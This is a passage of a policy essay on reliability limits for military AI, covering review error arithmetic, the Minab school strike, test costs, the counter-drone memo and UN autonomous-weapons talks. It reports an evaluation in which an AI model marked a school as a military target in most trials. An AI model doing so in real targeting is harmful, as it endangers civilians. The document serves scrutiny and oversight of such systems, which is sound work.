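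Some of that gap arose because the second group lacked good advice on three cases. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. It does show that bad advice still did harm despite training and a warning to be critical. Nobody has published a similar trial with military targeting staff. Medicine is a more favorable setting for human review, since a doctor with a written case has the facts needed to reject a wrong diagnosis. The reviewers at Minab apparently did not have the facts they needed, or did not know where to look for them.

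Distrust also causes errors. Kane and Chaudhry warn that staff will learn to bypass a model if nobody has identified how it fails. A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch all of the system's mistakes but make it useless.

### What happens when review time shrinks

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. If reviewers reject 70 of the wrong targets and approve all 900 correct ones, 30 of the 930 approved targets are wrong, or about 3.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before review. Human review has cut the error rate by about two-thirds, which is valuable, but the remaining 30 errors might still lead to homes being bombed.

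Suppose that each review takes 15 minutes, so 25 reviewers need ten hours to check 1,000 recommendations. Their commander then cuts the time to two minutes per review, and the share of errors they catch falls to 40 per cent. The same 25 people can now review 5,000 recommendations in less than seven hours. Maven can help to process that many targets in a day, according to Katrina Manson's book on the programme. The catch rates are invented, but the same calculation can be done with any others.

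| Recommendations | Wrong | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 per cent | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 40 per cent | 60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 per cent | 90 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 40 per cent | 300 |

The last row has ten times as many wrong targets as the first, although the software is no less accurate. To bring the number back down to 30, the system's error rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Faster review therefore requires a more reliable system, although the usual argument is that having a reviewer makes a less reliable one acceptable.

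Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, doubts that commanders will use the time AI saves to check targets more carefully. Manson and Chang report that he told a Stanford workshop that officers may use it to make more decisions instead of better ones. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can catch mistakes the others miss. If three reviewers each independently caught 70 per cent of errors, fewer than three of the 100 wrong recommendations would get through. But if all three consult the same database entry, the second and third will probably miss whatever the first missed, and close to 30 will get through. The site at Minab passed review by analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. A lawyer who reads "IRGC facility" can confirm that such a facility is a lawful target but has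 no way of knowing that the label is wrong.

Human review can make an unreliable system acceptable for some uses, but an army has to show that it does. It could plant known errors in the queue, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports test their baggage screeners similarly. Repeating the test with review times of 15 minutes, two minutes and 20 seconds would show how quickly the catch rate falls. Without such results, the assurance that "a human makes the final decision" establishes who is responsible but provides very little evidence of how often the decision is right.

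### Whether AI could catch what people miss

The best argument for these tools is that they might have prevented the strike on the school. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have found the school, and that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software can run such a search on every entry in a target list overnight and compare each site's newest image with its oldest, which no team of analysts has time to do. After the strike, Palantir built a tool to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed.

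Using AI to look for mistakes in a target list is much safer than using it to propose targets. If the software wrongly flags a real barracks as a mistake, an analyst loses an hour checking it. If it fails to flag a school, the army is no worse off than before, provided its people still check targets just as carefully.

A tool that flags wrong recommendations may not reduce the number that get past human reviewers. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of 100 wrong recommendations, 30 pass. If a new tool flags half of the 100 and reviewers still catch 70 per cent of the rest, only 15 pass. But if reviewers relax because they trust the tool, and their catch rate drops to 40 per cent, 30 pass again. Staff at Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to flag bad intelligence before it had any tool for doing so, and they could easily rely too much on a tool that catches only half the errors.

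The evidence that AI would have noticed the school is also mixed. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, asked several models to mark military targets on public satellite photographs of Minab from 2024 and 2025, which show the wall between the school and the base. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which did not exist when the strike took place, marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. The figure was 72 per cent when the researchers said that the images came from a video game, so the model marked the school almost as often when told that the scene was real.

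This was a simplified test, and some prompts asked for exactly three targets, which makes a model more likely to mark something. The test does not show which software the military used in February or whether that software contributed to the strike, but it weakens the claim that AI would be unlikely to make such a mistake. A model that could also search the web might well do better, and this would be easy to test. Anthropic called the results unacceptable, said that such uses break its rules, and repeated that frontier systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

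No army has published figures showing that AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian harm. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each crash gets more attention. The comparison is fair as a warning against judging a technology by its worst failures, but AI could greatly increase the number of strikes, while self-driving cars do not usually increase the number of journeys that much. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 4 per cent to 2, and an army then carried out three times as many strikes, it would hit 50 per cent more wrong targets than before. Showing that these tools protect civilians therefore requires both the error rate and the number of strikes, and so far the Pentagon has published only the number of strikes.

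## The cost of delay against the cost of failure

Opponents of limits answer that an armed force can't wait for figures like these, because delay causes deaths too. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Weighing these risks against each other is sensible, but the unclassified strategy gives no data on either. It names no rival and cites no battle that the United States lost, or nearly lost, because it adopted AI too slowly. It describes military AI as a race in which the United States already leads. The classified annexes may contain more evidence. The strategy also requires officials to measure how quickly projects deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but it does not require an error rate.

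### Deaths from delay and from haste

There is better evidence elsewhere that delay can kill. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes how American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles to protect them from roadside bombs. Delays of several years led to the deaths of hundreds of soldiers and marines. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) gives the example of early laser-guided bombs, which were technically ready during the Vietnam War well before the military used them widely. Long testing was one cause of that delay, along with disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine.

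Steckler's study also gives examples of rushed weapons. The military rushed the M-16 rifle to Vietnam, where it often failed marines in combat. The B-29 bomber went into production before its tests were complete, and engine trouble destroyed more B-29s than the enemy did. THAAD, a missile defence system, failed repeatedly in tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first THAAD unit entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract, so rushing can cause delay.

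A handful of cases can't establish whether delay or failure is the greater risk in general. They do show that reliability matters to soldiers as well as to civilians and campaigners, because the soldiers using an unreliable weapon are often the first people it endangers.

Troops also avoid equipment they don't trust. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Army helicopter units began deploying without the Shadow drones they were supposed to fly with, because they had more reliable aircraft for the same job. A system delivered early by skipping testing may therefore go unused. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, recommends testing AI in battlefield conditions that were not part of its training, so that troops can use it with "earned confidence rather than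 reflexive doubt".

### The race with rivals

The argument about rivals is that China or Russia will field autonomous weapons whatever the United States does, that a force which has to wait for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and that it would be too late to start developing these weapons once a war began. Steckler, who wants to keep safety testing, agrees that what the military has built, tested and trained with before a war will matter far more than what it can improvise during one.

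This argument counts against a particular limit only if there is evidence that the rival will field that kind of weapon, that the weapon will work, and that having the same weapon is a good defence against it. The best defence against an autonomous drone might be a gun or a net. A rival that fields an unreliable weapon first will probably also be the first to have accidents with it.

Hegseth's statements about who is ahead vary by technology. In the January strategy he claims a lead in military AI, but in a July 2025 memo quoted by DefenseScoop, he told the services that adversaries "have a head start" in small drones. Both statements could be true, but the second is largely about manufacturing. According to Steckler, Chinese drones make up more than 80 per cent of the global market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Looser testing rules would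 not reduce that dependence. Steckler also cites reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, which is a reason to test American systems more rigorously.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that claims of an AI arms race have already lowered the safety thresholds for military systems. They point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis during a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Safety engineers now use numerical "integrity levels". At the lowest level, a protective function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies have replaced such thresholds with general capability tests and loosely defined "safety cases", and that fear of China has made the substitution acceptable.

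Their evidence is mostly a comparison of standards and terminology, so it does not show how much more often systems fail as a result. But companies seem to relax their rules under competition. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model, in the same week it refused the Pentagon's demand. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dismantling oversight makes a country safer. If two rivals each save a year by skipping tests, neither gains on the other, and both end up with less reliable weapons.

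### Defences that must act faster than people

A ship could sink if an officer had to approve each shot at a missile that is seconds away. This argument is very strong where it applies, and Directive 3000.09 already reflects it by exempting such defences from senior review. Steckler likewise thinks full autonomy can save lives when a missile is heading for a city, but he warns that "defensive" is hard to define, since a Ukrainian unit might attack to drive back an invader.

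The argument justifies autonomy when people have no time to decide, but not whenever commanders want to act faster. Pilots reported waiting about five minutes for permission to attack in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Those waits came from rules about who had to approve an attack, so a machine could have eliminated the waits only if commanders had given up that approval. Whether that would have been justified depends on how many targets escaped during the waits and how many mistakes the waits prevented.

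### Comparison with human soldiers

Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and they make terrible mistakes. A limit that requires near perfection from machines could therefore leave decisions with people who do worse than the machines would.

Khlaaf and West reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in ways that are different and harder to predict. They are right that a lower error rate is not enough. Suppose that people make the wrong decision 4 per cent of the time and a machine 2 per cent, but the machine's errors do three times as much harm on average. If the average human error does one unit of harm, then over 1,000 decisions the people do 40 units and the machine does 60. But ignoring human performance also seems like a mistake, because not fielding the machine means continuing to rely on people.

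A fair comparison would give people and machines the same information and time, and weigh the severity of each side's errors. Very few such comparisons are public. In the 2024 Army comparison, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether that gap has narrowed. People who say that machines already make fewer targeting errors than soldiers may be right, but they have not published data to show it.

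### Learning from use

No test range can fully reproduce a war, so some evidence about a weapon comes only from using it in combat. Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days. Ukraine has gone furthest with this approach. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one to two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks. Combat has also exposed faults that earlier tests missed. American Switchblade drones performed poorly in Ukraine because their initial testing had not prepared them for the jamming there.

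A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that when new equipment goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That works for a cheap drone with a pilot, because the failure is obvious and the loss is small. It works much less well for a weapon that chooses its own targets out of sight, because its errors may go unnoticed. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and Steckler says pilots remain in demand because people still outperform the available autonomous systems.

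Using a system also produces evidence only if somebody records its errors. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee, but by August the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines and set up none of them. A military that plans to learn by using its systems needs such bodies even more than one that tests everything beforehand.

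### Elected governments and suppliers

Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions about war, but not a software company's board. A company also sees little of the threat intelligence that might justify a risk. *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, adds that AI companies have spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons. If the comparison is accurate, the paper argues, an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control the technology.

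This is a good argument against letting suppliers set permanent military policy, and some critics of the Pentagon accept it. Rosen writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contracts are no substitute for proper governance. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems in delegating such decisions to companies, but they add that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge of how to use these tools.

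But this argument is about who should set a limit, not whether there should be one. An elected government could itself adopt Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons. Elections also don't affect how reliably a drone recognizes tractors. And "the government" in this dispute has mostly meant the Pentagon and the White House. Congress, which voters also elect, has passed no law on the question.

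Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and society should then decide how much of it to accept. Under this division of labour, suppliers would have no veto, but they and the military's own engineers would have to report how often the systems fail, because elected officials can't decide whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how large it is.

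### How many obstacles are safety limits

Steckler sorts the obstacles slowing military adoption of AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural resistance, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into military units, and human oversight. Only testing and human oversight are mainly safety limits.

The other causes can produce long delays by themselves. The Army took 12 years to replace its physical fitness test. Replicator, the Pentagon's drone programme, aimed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucratic hurdles, such as a requirement to use the services' existing contracts. Steckler adds that American factories could not produce enough drones.

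Two of the eight groups do not necessarily account for a quarter of the delay. Steckler cites a RAND report that testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, but testing can take up a larger share of the time. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew about a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Those six years included further development as well as safety assessments. Accidents grounded the helicopters in 2020, and the Navy decided to give them up in 2024, so a shorter assessment might not have helped much. The groups also overlap, because a problem found in testing may be a technical one, such as a drone's inability to tell a wrecked tank from a working one.

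Some delays could shrink without any loss of reliability. Kane and Chaudhry write that certifying software as secure enough for a military network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time its maker may have replaced it. They would give frequently updated models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously. They would not relax the separate, independent check on whether the model does its job to save time.

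### A break-even error rate

A simple rule can make the comparison between delay and failure explicit. Suppose that each right decision by the Army's tank-hunting drone gains b compared with the Army's present method, and each wrong decision loses c. If the error rate is e, the average gain per decision is (1 − e)b − ec. Fielding the drone pays when this is above zero, which means when

e < b / (b + c)

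The present method's mistakes are already included, because b and c measure the difference from it.

| Loss from a wrong decision | Fielding pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|
| Equal to the gain from a right one | 50 per cent |
| 9 times the gain | 10 per cent |
| 99 times the gain | 1 per cent |
| 999 times the gain | 0.1 per cent |

A drone that chooses which road to photograph might belong near the top of the table, since a wrong choice wastes an hour, while one that attacks vehicles in a town belongs much further down. A 2 per cent error rate would be excellent for the photography drone but unacceptable for the attack drone, so both sides can be right about different systems.

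### What the tests cost

Suppose c is 99 times b. The error rate then has to be below 1 per cent, and showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 flights without a failure. At ten flights a day, the test lasts 30 days. In service, the drone would make 20 decisions a day.

If the drone is good, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it gains 0.9b per decision, so a 30-day delay for testing loses 540b. Even this drone has a 26 per cent chance of failing once in the test and being rejected. If rejection keeps it out of service for the rest of the year, this risk adds an average loss of about 1,560b, for a total of 2,100b. If the drone is bad, with an error rate of 3 per cent, it loses 2b per decision, or 14,600b if it is fielded untested for a year. Testing first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the drone is bad is more than about one in eight.

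This assumes that nobody notices the bad drone's errors for a year. If soldiers noticed them and withdrew the drone after 30 days, it would do only 1,200b of damage, and testing first would be worthwhile only if the chance of a bad drone were above about 64 per cent. The case for learning from use is therefore stronger when errors are easier to see.

The Army could also shorten the test. As an invented example, suppose b is worth $20,000, perhaps because a successful drone attack saves that much in artillery shells. The 30-day delay then costs about $11 million, while 300 test flights at $5,000 each cost $1.5 million. With three times as many aircraft and test ranges, the Army could finish in ten days and reduce the cost of delay by about $7 million. The Pentagon has cut its central testing office, but this example suggests that when waiting is expensive, an army should consider buying more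 testing capacity before it considers skipping tests.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule uses an average loss, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose one decision in 10,000 leads the drone to shoot down an airliner, a loss of 50,000b. This adds 5b to the average loss per decision, which is more than a right decision gains. Yet the drone would have a 97 per cent chance of completing 299 test flights without showing the fault. If a weapon could cause such a disaster, its users need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the test result, such as keeping it far from air routes.

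The rule also adds up decisions as if each were separate, but one mistaken attack on another country's warship could start a conflict whose harm outweighs the gains from all the drone's successes. And b may not last, because a rival may respond by fielding similar weapons. Steckler warns that carelessly handing decisions to machines could lower the threshold for war and speed up escalation.

The Army receives the benefit b, but people with no say in its decision may bear most of the loss. A wrong attack may kill a farmer who has no vote in the country that built the drone. If the Army counted civilian harm at a tenth of its real size, it would use c = 9.9b instead of 99b and accept an error rate of up to 9 per cent.

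Estimates of b may be the weakest part of the calculation. AI greatly sped up the American strikes on Iran, but Steckler judges that the extra speed and scale did not bring strategic success. If b is half what the Army assumed, the break-even error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the number of failure-free flights needed roughly doubles. Suppliers and programme managers have a reason to overestimate b, while campaigners may be tempted to overestimate c.

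### Who has to prove what

Directive 3000.09 places the burden of proof on those who want to field an autonomous weapon. Hegseth has been trying to shift that burden to those who want to wait. In July 2025 he wrote that "our major risk is risk-avoidance", according to Fox News, and his January strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers".

Critics can rarely prove that a weapon is unreliable, because the military and its suppliers hold the weapon and the test data. If critics had to prove it, a bad weapon could win approval because no outsider could test it. It would be just as unfair to make the military prove that a weapon will never fail, since no test can prove this.

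Officials can avoid both extremes by choosing the required error rate and confidence level before testing starts. Lowering the confidence level from 95 to 50 per cent would shorten the drone's test from 299 flights to 69. The good drone's chance of passing would rise from 74 to 93 per cent, but the bad drone's chance would also rise, from almost zero to about 12 per cent. A country fighting off an invasion might reasonably accept that risk, which would be harder to justify in peacetime.

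### The counter-drone memo

The Pentagon's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment tries to count delay as a risk, and the problem it addresses is real. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, confused policies had left some US bases unable to protect themselves adequately from drones.

In the corrected copy of 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. The instruction to record delays was unchanged by the correction, which Vincent explains mainly changed how legal reviews were handled. It removed references to a deputy general counsel and sent completed reviews through the task force's legal adviser.

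The St. Kitts Nevis Observer published the text of the Pentagon's release on the September version. Officials may give interim, conditional or time-limited approval when tests support "low or manageable risk". If an official does not act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it must notify the secretary's office. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may use the equipment. ExecutiveGov reports that every rejection must come with a signed explanation.

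The memo corrects a real bias toward delay. Officials may face an investigation for approving a dangerous weapon, but they usually face no consequences for delaying a useful one, even if a drone hits an unprotected base in the meantime. Interim approval is also a sensible compromise, because a base could use a tested net gun while the paperwork continues.

But a record of delays doesn't measure the harm they cause, because refusing a useless gadget would add one entry, the same as refusing an excellent one. The release describes no such record for approvals that turn out badly, such as a jammer that interferes with an airliner. Officials who have to sign a rejection but not an account of the risks of approval may start approving doubtful requests. The benefits are also uncertain. Vincent (2026) reported in *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input on real-world threat*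 that in November the task force was seeking threat assessments from the intelligence agencies.

The Pentagon could use its record to estimate b and c. For each delayed request, it could check whether drones appeared over the base during the delay and whether the equipment would probably have stopped them. For each approval, it could count the drones the equipment stopped and the accidents it caused. After a year it would have some evidence about which risk is larger, at least for counter-drone equipment.

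### Bans, staged approval and limits that lapse

A limit can respond to new evidence in several ways.

| Limit | How it ends | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Lawmakers or treaty members repeal it | Disasters too rare or severe for tests to rule out | May keep out a good system and discourages testing |
| Staged approval | Officials widen the permitted use as results come in | Errors that are visible and limited in each stage | Good results in easy conditions may not carry over |
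| Lapsing limit | It ends when a specified test result appears | A narrow task with measurable errors | Developers may build the system to pass the test |

A ban is the easiest of these to understand and check. It also avoids arguments about test results, which is valuable if the people running the tests want the weapon to pass. But it gives a developer little reason to find out how reliable a system is, because no result would change the rule.

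Under staged approval, the Army might first let its drone attack only tanks in an empty desert, with an operator able to stop it. After enough flights without a wrong attack, officials could allow it near roads, and much later near villages. Each stage limits the damage while producing evidence that a test range can't. Officials might move to the next stage just because the schedule requires it, so they should write down in advance the result needed for each stage and the number of errors that would send the drone back to the previous one. The counter-drone memo's interim approvals resemble a first stage, but the published account gives no such numbers.

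A limit that lapses when a system passes a stated test commits the military and its critics to a standard in advance. Congress could prohibit drones from choosing targets in towns without human approval until an independent laboratory showed that their error rate stayed below a stated figure, in stated conditions, while a team tried to fool them. The military would know what it had to demonstrate, and critics could not raise the standard each time a drone met it. The limit should return if engineers substantially change the software. A limit that lapsed on a fixed date would be much weaker, since the military could wait for the date without running any tests.

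This form would have suited Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons. If Amodei had named a sufficient level of reliability and a test for it, the Pentagon could have disputed the figure or tried to meet it. The Pentagon might still have refused, because it objected to any supplier setting such conditions, but it would have found it harder to call the restriction a permanent veto.

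## International limits and objections that do not rest on reliability

Some critics would object to a military drone even if it never made a mistake. A limit that lapses when a weapon passes a reliability test can therefore satisfy only people who object to the weapon's errors. Diplomats in Geneva have usually addressed both kinds of objection in the same paragraphs, which makes it hard to tell which limits could be lifted with better evidence of reliability.

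### What a commander must be able to foresee

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, and forbids attacks whose effects they cannot confine to those targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to check a target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

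None of these rules requires certainty. An artillery officer knows that some shells will fall short, and roughly how far, so she can keep her fire away from a village. An officer who launches a weapon that picks its own targets needs comparable knowledge of what it will attack, where and when.

Suppose the Army's drone searches an area containing four enemy tanks. Three are in fields and the fourth is beside a block of flats where 40 people live. An officer ordering four separate strikes could approve three and refuse the fourth. An officer who launches the drone doesn't know which tank it will find, so she has to judge the whole search at once, including the flats. She could exclude the streets around the flats, but only if she knows the drone will stay inside its boundary.

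If the drone in this example recognises tanks perfectly, it satisfies much of the rule of distinction, but proportionality also depends on who is nearby and how much destroying the tank would help at that point in the battle. Precaution is a further problem if a school class walks past after launch. A person watching a video link can abort the attack, but if the drone is out of radio contact, it has to detect the children itself.

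Test results could show that a weapon's effects are foreseeable in a certain kind of place and for a set length of time, which would remove much of the legal objection. They can't provide a figure for how much civilian harm is "excessive", a question the law leaves to the judgement of a reasonable commander.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people, and restricts all others, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

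The first ban would work much like a test, because it would not cover weapons whose effects users can anticipate and limit. The ICRC treats the ban as an application of the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, and wanted to support it with requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The second ban would apply to any weapon triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. A mine can be very reliable, since it explodes when almost anyone steps on it. Governments banned mines largely because mines explode under children as well as soldiers and remain dangerous long after a war.

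The ICRC gives two reasons for this ban besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also get hold of them. A machine that recognised surrender better than soldiers do would considerably weaken the concern about civilians and soldiers. It would do less to address the concern about policing, because police must decide whether force is necessary at all. The concern about armed groups and criminals would grow, because a weapon that reliably finds people would be more useful to them.

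Because the proposal treats people and objects differently, an autonomous weapon could target a tank and kill the crew inside, but it could not target a soldier standing next to the tank. This distinction makes sense if the concern is error, because a person, unlike a tank, can surrender or fall wounded in a second. It is harder to justify if the concern is that machines should not kill people, because an attack on the tank can also kill people.

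### What the UN text kept

Negotiators removed wording that supported objections based on reliability as well as other objections. The ICRC notes that the December 2025 draft would have limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 draft dropped this limit. According to Human Rights Watch, the text adopted in September also lost its references to explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons.

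Delegations had argued over predictability through several drafts. In an automatic UN transcript, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, tells them that the terms were problematic for some delegations, while others considered them a crucial condition for using the weapons lawfully. In another UN transcript, Singapore says that the United Arab Emirates and other delegations kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. The question was reasonable, because a treaty that demanded "adequate" reliability without a figure, or a procedure for setting one, would leave each government to judge its own weapons, much as the Pentagon does now. Negotiators could have agreed on such a procedure, but they deleted the words instead.

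Some of the idea remained. A week after the Group adopted its report, in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A lawyer could argue that nobody can understand the anticipated effects of an unpredictable weapon. France told the same meeting that experts still had to work on the technical features of testing, the legal review of modified weapons, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

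### What governments want

Russia opposes new rules. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law already covers these weapons fully, that he saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. He also said the weapons could reduce the harm of war, but gave no evidence.

The United States welcomed the Group's report and proposed to continue clarifying how existing law applies. It suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about states' own practice. Reuters reported that during the September negotiations the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement over a weapon. Its request for more time may be sincere, because the questions it wants to study are difficult, but the extra time would also postpone a treaty it does not want.

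China supports developing rules by consensus within the convention. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, operate without any human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, China would give up very little, because hardly any army would want such a weapon.

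India called the agreed text a strong foundation but wanted to keep deliberating. Its ambassador said states live in "different security realities" and warned against stigmatizing the technology or impeding legitimate research. India borders two nuclear-armed rivals, which probably makes it reluctant to accept a limit that either might ignore.

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128). Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Panama proposed that the Group meet for no more than five days if it had to repeat the same discussions.

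### The review conference and the General Assembly

In Geneva, the convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed before the November 2026 review conference to open negotiations on binding rules, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference's president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

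The new mandate is still stronger than the old one because the Group may now develop an instrument, not just its elements, and recommend whether it should be binding. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". However, any government that blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028.

Treaty supporters do much better in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. In December 2025, the Assembly had adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. That resolution arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva, yet the United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts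 More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside Geneva, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither of those treaties. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could be stricter than anything agreed in Geneva, but it would probably not bind the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons. Even South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, cautioned at the preparatory meeting against moving the talks.

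### Declarations without a treaty

Governments that do not want a treaty have sometimes signed voluntary texts. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it agree to conduct legal reviews of weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train staff to avoid automation bias, test systems rigorously for well-defined uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. The declaration resembles Directive 3000.09, and neither specifies an error rate.

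A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, called REAIM, has produced three more texts. The latest, agreed in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and calls for risk assessments and robust testing. Its signatories include Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
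| The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

These texts have some use even though nobody can enforce them, because a government's own auditors and legislators can hold it to a promise of rigorous testing. But the commitments in the A Coruña text were very limited, and the two countries with the most advanced military AI still declined to sign it. Uncertainty about the systems' reliability probably does not explain their refusal, because none of the commitments would have stopped either country from fielding a weapon that worked.

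### Who answers for a wrongful death

Three academic arguments underlie much of the moral debate. A useful way to test them is to suppose that soldiers wrongly kill civilians in four of every 1,000 attacks and that an autonomous drone doing the same job would do so in one.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. If a soldier had done this, a court could try the soldier. Sparrow considers who could take the soldier's place:

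- The programmers may have warned the military that the machine could choose wrongly, and a truly autonomous machine will sometimes make choices that they could not predict.
- The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- The machine itself cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

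Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is unethical because nobody can justly be held responsible for what it does. A lower error rate does not directly refute this argument. Our drone prevents three wrongful attacks in every 1,000, but there may still be nobody to blame for the remaining one.

Blaming the officer is unfair in large part because she cannot foresee what the machine will do, so better evidence would still weaken Sparrow's argument. If tests show that the drone sometimes mistakes tractors for tanks, and she launches it over farmland at harvest time, she can fairly be held responsible for the result. Sparrow was also writing about machines much more independent than a Harpy, whose crew and designers know what kind of signal it attacks.

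Some unforeseeable errors would remain, as they do with ordinary weapons. When a well-maintained missile veers off course, people usually call it an accident and don't conclude that missiles are unethical. Sparrow would reply that the missile made no choice, but that reply is more convincing for the machine he imagines than for a drone that matches images against a profile.

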